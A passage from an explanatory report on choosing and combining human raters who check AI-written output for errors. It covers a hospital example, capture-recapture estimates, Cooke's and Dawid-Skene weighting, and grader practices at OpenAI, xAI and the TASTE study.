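The skin diagnosis study suggested that people are also at a disadvantage when they see advice before forming a view. The translators and maintainers had no machine verdict on particular errors to sway them, so some of the apparent difference between occupations could come from the order of the task.

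Groups are easiest to compare on matters of fact, such as whether a drug reverses heparin. People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot was too comforting. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* tested whether features such as wording and length could predict which cases would divide physicians. Its best model had an AUC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper cites an earlier study that reached 0.78 for photographs of diabetic retinopathy, a more standardised task. For open-ended health answers, it is hard to predict where a second opinion would differ and even harder to determine which opinion is right.

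### What no case isolates

The largest gap in the evidence is how practice affects error-catching among people with the same credential. The closest evidence comes from five clinicians who no longer treated patients and slightly preferred a model's replies, but five is far too few to settle the question. The comparisons of senior with newer call screeners, and of translators with crowd workers, don't isolate the effect of practice.

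Several other comparisons are missing:

- people with and without a qualification who have done the same work for equally long
- heavy users and non-users with the same job and training, scored on the false claims they catch
- nurses, pharmacists and physicians checking the same answers for advice that nobody could follow on a ward
- mixed pairs of raters against pairs from one background, at similar false-alarm rates
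- project maintainers against equally skilled engineers from outside

The last of these would probably be the easiest to add. METR already has 296 AI-written changes with maintainers' verdicts and reasons, and could give the changes to engineers who have never worked on the projects.

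## Recruiting raters and combining their judgements

An organisation that wants raters to catch its model's errors has to choose those raters on incomplete evidence, then decide what to do when they disagree. A poor rule for handling disagreement can cancel the benefit of choosing good raters.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 passages of AI-written advice for its wards, and 100 of them contain one error each. Sixty of the errors are factual, such as the wrong antidote to heparin. The other forty are practical, meaning the advice doesn't fit the work, such as a turning schedule that two nurses can't keep. A credentialed expert catches 70% of the factual errors and 20% of the practical ones, while a practitioner catches 40% and 60%. These rates are made up because no study has measured them.

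The expert catches 50 errors alone, and the practitioner catches 48. The figures for pairs assume that two raters err independently within each class of error. Two experts both miss 9% of the factual errors (30% of 30%) and 64% of the practical ones (80% of 80%), so together they catch 69 errors.

| Pair | Errors that at least one flags | Errors that both flag |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 69 | 31 |
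| Two practitioners | 72 | 24 |
| One expert and one practitioner | 76 | 22 |

The mixed pair does best when one flag is enough and worst when both raters must flag, because its members tend to notice different things. If a hospital hired a pharmacist and a nurse for their different knowledge but acted only when both flagged an error, it would do better with two pharmacists, and better still with one pharmacist working alone.

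The rule for combining ratings also affected the results when physicians and equity specialists rated health answers for bias. On the answers that both groups rated, Pfohl and colleagues found that individual specialists reported bias about 14 percentage points more often than individual physicians. The gap narrowed to about six points by majority vote and widened when one report was enough to count an answer as biased.

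The wider gap isn't evidence that the specialists saw different problems, because counting an answer as flagged when any rater in a group flags it also widens the gap when one group is readier to flag. Suppose three raters each flag 8% of answers, three others each flag 22%, and all six judge independently. Counting any flag then widens the gap between the groups from 14 points to about 30.

### False alarms and cost

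Suppose each rater in the example also flags 5% of the 900 sound passages. One rater then raises 45 false alarms. A pair raises about 88 if a flag from either rater counts, and about two if both must flag the passage.

The mixed pair looks much worse if the practitioner is just quicker to object. If the practitioner's false-alarm rate is 15%, the pair would catch seven more errors than two experts would, but it would raise 173 false alarms, 85 more than the experts.

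Suppose that reading all the passages takes 50 hours, that experts cost $120 an hour and practitioners $40, and that checking each flag costs $20. Any flag counts, and everyone's false-alarm rate is again 5%. The last column assumes that practitioners miss many of the same factual errors, instead of different ones. None of them knows the facts behind half of these errors, and each catches 80% of the rest, so each still catches 40% overall.

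| Team | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost | Errors caught if practitioners share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 69 | 88 | $15,100 | 69 |
| Two practitioners | 72 | 88 | $7,200 | 62 |
| One expert and one practitioner | 76 | 88 | $11,300 | 76 |
| Three practitioners | 84 | 128 | $10,300 | 67 |

Three practitioners catch more errors than the mixed pair, for less money, if they miss errors independently. But if they tend to miss the same errors, the third adds little and the mixed pair is clearly better. It is therefore worth paying for raters with different backgrounds when people with the same background miss the same things, as the physicians and equity specialists who accepted the claim about skin thickness may have done. When raters miss errors mainly through lapses of attention, adding another rater of the cheapest competent kind is probably better.

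The table treats all errors as equally serious. A hospital might reasonably pay far more to catch a wrong antidote than an awkward schedule.

### Estimating how many errors nobody found

*Capture-recapture* estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between the errors two raters find. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

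With two raters, the estimated total number of errors is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each rater found and m is the number both found. The true total in the example is 100.

| Pair | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 50 and 50 | 31 | 81 |
| Two practitioners | 48 and 48 | 24 | 96 |
| One expert and one practitioner | 50 and 48 | 21.6 | 111 |

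The formula assumes that the second rater is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first rater found it. Two experts break this assumption because both find factual errors easily and tend to miss practical ones. Their large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. The members of the mixed pair have different strengths, so they overlap less and the estimate of the total number of errors is too high.

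Applying the formula to each class separately gives the right totals of 60 and 40 for every pair, but the counts can become very small. Two experts each find only eight practical errors and share 1.6 of them on average. The estimate is 64 if they share one and 32 if they share two, and the formula gives no answer if they share none. The overlap also can't reveal a kind of error that neither rater can see.

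The hospital also has to confirm that the flagged errors are real before counting them. If two experts' false alarms stayed in the count, each expert would seem to have found 95 errors, with about 33 in common, and the estimate would rise from 81 to 271.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a document. Petersson, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin reviewed that work in 2004 and found that most evaluations recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, but they found few reports of the method being used in real projects. For AI output, a low estimate from similar raters is weak evidence that few errors remain. A big difference between the estimates from similar and mixed pairs is more useful, because it suggests that the two groups are finding different errors.

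### Weighting raters by their answers to test questions

An organisation can give more weight to the judgements of people who have done well on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed the best-known method for this and set it out in a 1991 book. It is for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve.

The organiser starts with test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

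The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would be at least this far off by luck. For n questions, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), where sᵢ are the observed shares and pᵢ the ideal ones. With 20 questions, an expert whose results split 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1, while an overconfident expert whose results split 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

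The organiser multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can include the true value by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were twice as informative, that expert would get only about 1% of the weight in a panel of two.

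The evidence favours Cooke's weights over equal ones, though not by as much as early results suggested. Weights chosen using a set of questions will naturally look good on those same questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them, and they did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke did a larger test in 2017, setting the weights on 80% of each study's questions and scoring them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies because they produced much narrower combined ranges, although their accuracy scores were somewhat lower than with equal weights.

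These studies were about numerical estimates, so their results may not carry over to people who flag errors in text. Planted errors are the obvious equivalent of Cooke's test questions. Weighting raters by their performance on planted errors fails when there are too few to tell skill from luck, or when they don't resemble the errors the model makes. It also can't help much in the hospital example if each rater gets a single weight. The expert catches 50% of all errors and the practitioner 48%, so their weights would be nearly equal even though they are good at different things.

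### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together, which they illustrated with anaesthetists judging whether patients were fit for surgery. For raters who flag errors, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each passage as a provisional answer.
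2. Use those answers to estimate each rater's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and how common errors are.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each passage contains an error, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method can identify a careless rater without an answer key, because that rater's flags bear little relation to anyone else's. It can also correct for a rater who is consistently too strict. It requires several raters who each judge many passages and whose mistakes are independent given the true answer.

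Shared blind spots violate that last requirement. Suppose 20 of 100 passages contain errors. Two raters with the same outdated training flag the same ten errors and miss the other ten. A third rater flags all 20, and nobody raises a false alarm. The majority vote finds ten errors, so the method estimates that the first two raters are perfect and that the third, who made no mistakes, has a false-alarm rate of 11%. It then uses those rates to reject the ten errors that only the third rater caught, and further rounds don't change the result.

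Dawid and Skene's method has given mixed results in tests on crowd workers. In 2017 Zheng and colleagues compared it with majority vote and 15 other ways of inferring the truth from crowd workers' answers, and none was best on all five data sets. Equal weights are a sensible default when there are few ratings per person, since badly estimated weights can do more harm than none. When raters disagree on principle, as the three psychiatrists did about reminders that an answer came from an AI, Dawid and Skene's method will treat the less common view as a mistake.

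### Weighting by kind of error

A rater can have a different weight for each class of error. In the hospital example, suppose raters mark every flag as factual or practical, and half their false alarms are factual and half practical. The table shows the chance that a flag is right, depending on who raised it.

| Who flagged the passage | Factual flag | Practical flag |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 52% | 12% |
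| Practitioner only | 24% | 45% |
| Both | 97% | 89% |

For example, about 25 of the factual flags that only the expert raises are correct and about 23 are false alarms, so such a flag is right about 52% of the time. Equal weights would count it the same as a practical flag that only the expert raises, which is right about one time in eight.

If the hospital acted only on the expert's factual flags and the practitioner's practical ones, it would catch 66 errors with about 48 false flags. That is 16 more errors than the expert catches alone, with almost the same number of false flags. Acting on every flag would catch 76 errors but roughly double the false flags. At $20 to check each flag, the ten extra errors would cost about $110 each to catch. A hospital should probably check those flags too if the errors could hurt someone, but a publisher worried about awkward phrasing might decide not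 to.

Nobody in the seven cases has compared class weights with equal weights on the same raters, so the case for class weights is an inference. The most direct support comes from the translated research abstracts, where subject experts and translators missed different errors. Class weights will mislead when the classes are wrong or when raters can't agree which class an error belongs to. They also need more data, because the hospital now has to estimate a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for every person in every class.

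### OpenAI's graders

Current practice relies more on recruiting raters carefully than on weighting their judgements. For *GDPval*, a large test of AI on office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers. Each needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them to write tasks.

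A generalist first checked that each task met the project's rules. Someone from the occupation then checked that the task was realistic and that a colleague could do it, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. OpenAI promoted writers to reviewer because their own tasks had been good, which is closer to testing performance than to counting years of experience.

Other professionals from the same occupation then compared finished work by a person and by a model, without being told which was which. A first review took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task from scratch.

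Two professional graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. This gap of about five points can understate the difference in accuracy. Suppose that one piece of work is always better, that graders err independently, and that ties are ignored. These rates then imply that each professional is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 74%. A majority of three professionals would be right about 92% of the time. If some disagreements are matters of taste, adding more graders will not bring that figure to 100%.

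Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Companies may therefore need more graders per item as models improve. The researchers also had additional professionals review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these reviews, the professional preferred the model's version, and in about 3% the professional called it catastrophic. Recording only wins and losses would not have revealed the doubtful losses or the dangerous ones.

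The study is less informative about practitioners' special knowledge. It left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, on a company's own software or on talking to other people, and local practice probably matters most in those tasks. It also had no generalists grade the same work, so it can't show what the graders' experience added. An organisation can get closer to local practice by using its own tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

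### xAI's tutors

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the people who trained its Grok chatbot, a third of its annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The company told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist "tutors". It also announced that it would make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports.

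xAI had tested its tutors on subjects including coding, finance, medicine, safety and the model's behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. Such tests are useful only if they resemble the work. A good score in a finance exam doesn't show that someone will notice a wrong figure in a fluent answer about bonds.

In early 2026 xAI was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians. By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team, which still included hundreds of experts, was getting a new head.

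xAI described its specialists as "adding huge value" but published no comparison with the generalists. The change shows what one company was willing to pay for, and budgets or a new training method could explain it as easily as better error-catching could. Tutors also write and demonstrate good answers, and someone may be excellent at that without being good at finding faults.

### Discussion and confidence in judging safety proposals

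In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to combine judgements of whether AI safety research proposals were any good, a question with no answer key. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

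At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of discussion and confidence. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't help, giving 57% agreement compared with 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion.

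Their results are weaker evidence that discussion itself helps. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but those figures are based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the rise could be due to chance. Discussion may also have changed who felt confident, leaving the easier cases in the confident group. Still, asking raters how sure they are takes almost no effort, and here it separated useful judgements from noise better than averaging did.

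The transcripts help explain the disagreements. A language model sorted 129 of them by main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading can correct a misreading and a specialist can supply the earlier work, but neither will settle how much weight novelty should get.

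The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that person's preference an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. The 77% figure applies only to these clear cases. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

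Baig and colleagues recommend assigning future raters to their narrower areas of expertise. They didn't test this, but it would deal with some of the disagreements that came from raters not knowing earlier work.

### A procedure for recruiting and combining raters

The steps below combine these methods for an organisation like the hospital. No study has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies widely.

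To list the error classes, a pharmacist, a nurse and a daily user of language models could each read 50 real answers and write down every objection before seeing one another's notes. The hospital would then group the objections and keep an "other" category for problems that fit no group. There is reasonable evidence for involving several kinds of people, since a developer and two scientists used noticeably different labels for faults in the same answers. How much a better list improves detection is unknown, although a checklist did help scientists notice false citations.

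Each candidate rater should take a screening test that mixes passages containing planted errors, say 20 of each class, with 100 or more sound passages. The errors should come from the model's real mistakes where possible, and people outside the candidate pool should confirm them. Candidates should include people with and without the usual credentials, because there is little evidence that a credential or a long career predicts how well someone will do on the test.

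A test with twenty errors gives only a rough score. Someone who catches 60% of such errors in the long run will usually score between 8 and 16. If 40 people with that ability took the test, the best would probably score 16 or 17 and look outstanding. The hospital should therefore test the people it shortlists on a second set and use only the second score. Retesting has some direct support, since the freelancers Russell and colleagues selected with a test of AI-written articles stayed accurate on the next two batches. Its value for factual and practical errors in real advice is an inference. People may look harder during a test than in their daily work, so the hospital should also plant a few errors there.

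Items can be routed by class, with the pharmacist checking the drugs and the nurse checking whether the ward can follow the advice. Both also read the same random tenth of all items in full, so the hospital can see what each would have missed and use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors both missed. The case for routing is mostly inferred from examples like the one above. There is good evidence that people find more of what they are told to look for, as developers did with security flaws, but the same focus can make them miss other things, which is partly why both read the random tenth.

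The hospital keeps dissent visible by recording, for each flag, who raised it, the class of error, how serious the error would be, how sure the rater is and why. It keeps the rater's first judgement even if the rater changes it after a discussion. One flag for a dangerous error is enough for a second look if the rater has a good record with that class of error.

With larger panels, a majority vote can miss real errors, while acting on any single flag can raise too many false alarms. A majority vote would have missed the false claim about skin thickness, which only two of ten raters flagged. But if ten independent raters each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 40% of sound answers will get at least one flag. Requiring two flags would cut that to about 9% and would still have caught the false claim about skin. The right threshold depends on the raters and how much harm a miss would do, so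 the hospital should choose it using planted errors rather than cases it already knows about.

The arithmetic here holds if the raters are independent. A fuller record would plausibly help a hospital make better decisions, but this is untested. Disagreements about what counts as a good answer should go to whoever is responsible for the policy.

The hospital should retest raters when the model changes, because a new model may make different mistakes, or make the old ones in more convincing prose. It should keep some planted errors the same, to see whether raters have changed, and add new ones from the new model's output. The best evidence for retesting is that the heavy user missed most of a new model's articles, though that test was of recognising AI text, not catching errors. A pharmacist's knowledge of heparin should stay useful longer than a list of a model's favourite words, so retesting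 is probably most urgent for raters who rely on knowing the model's habits.
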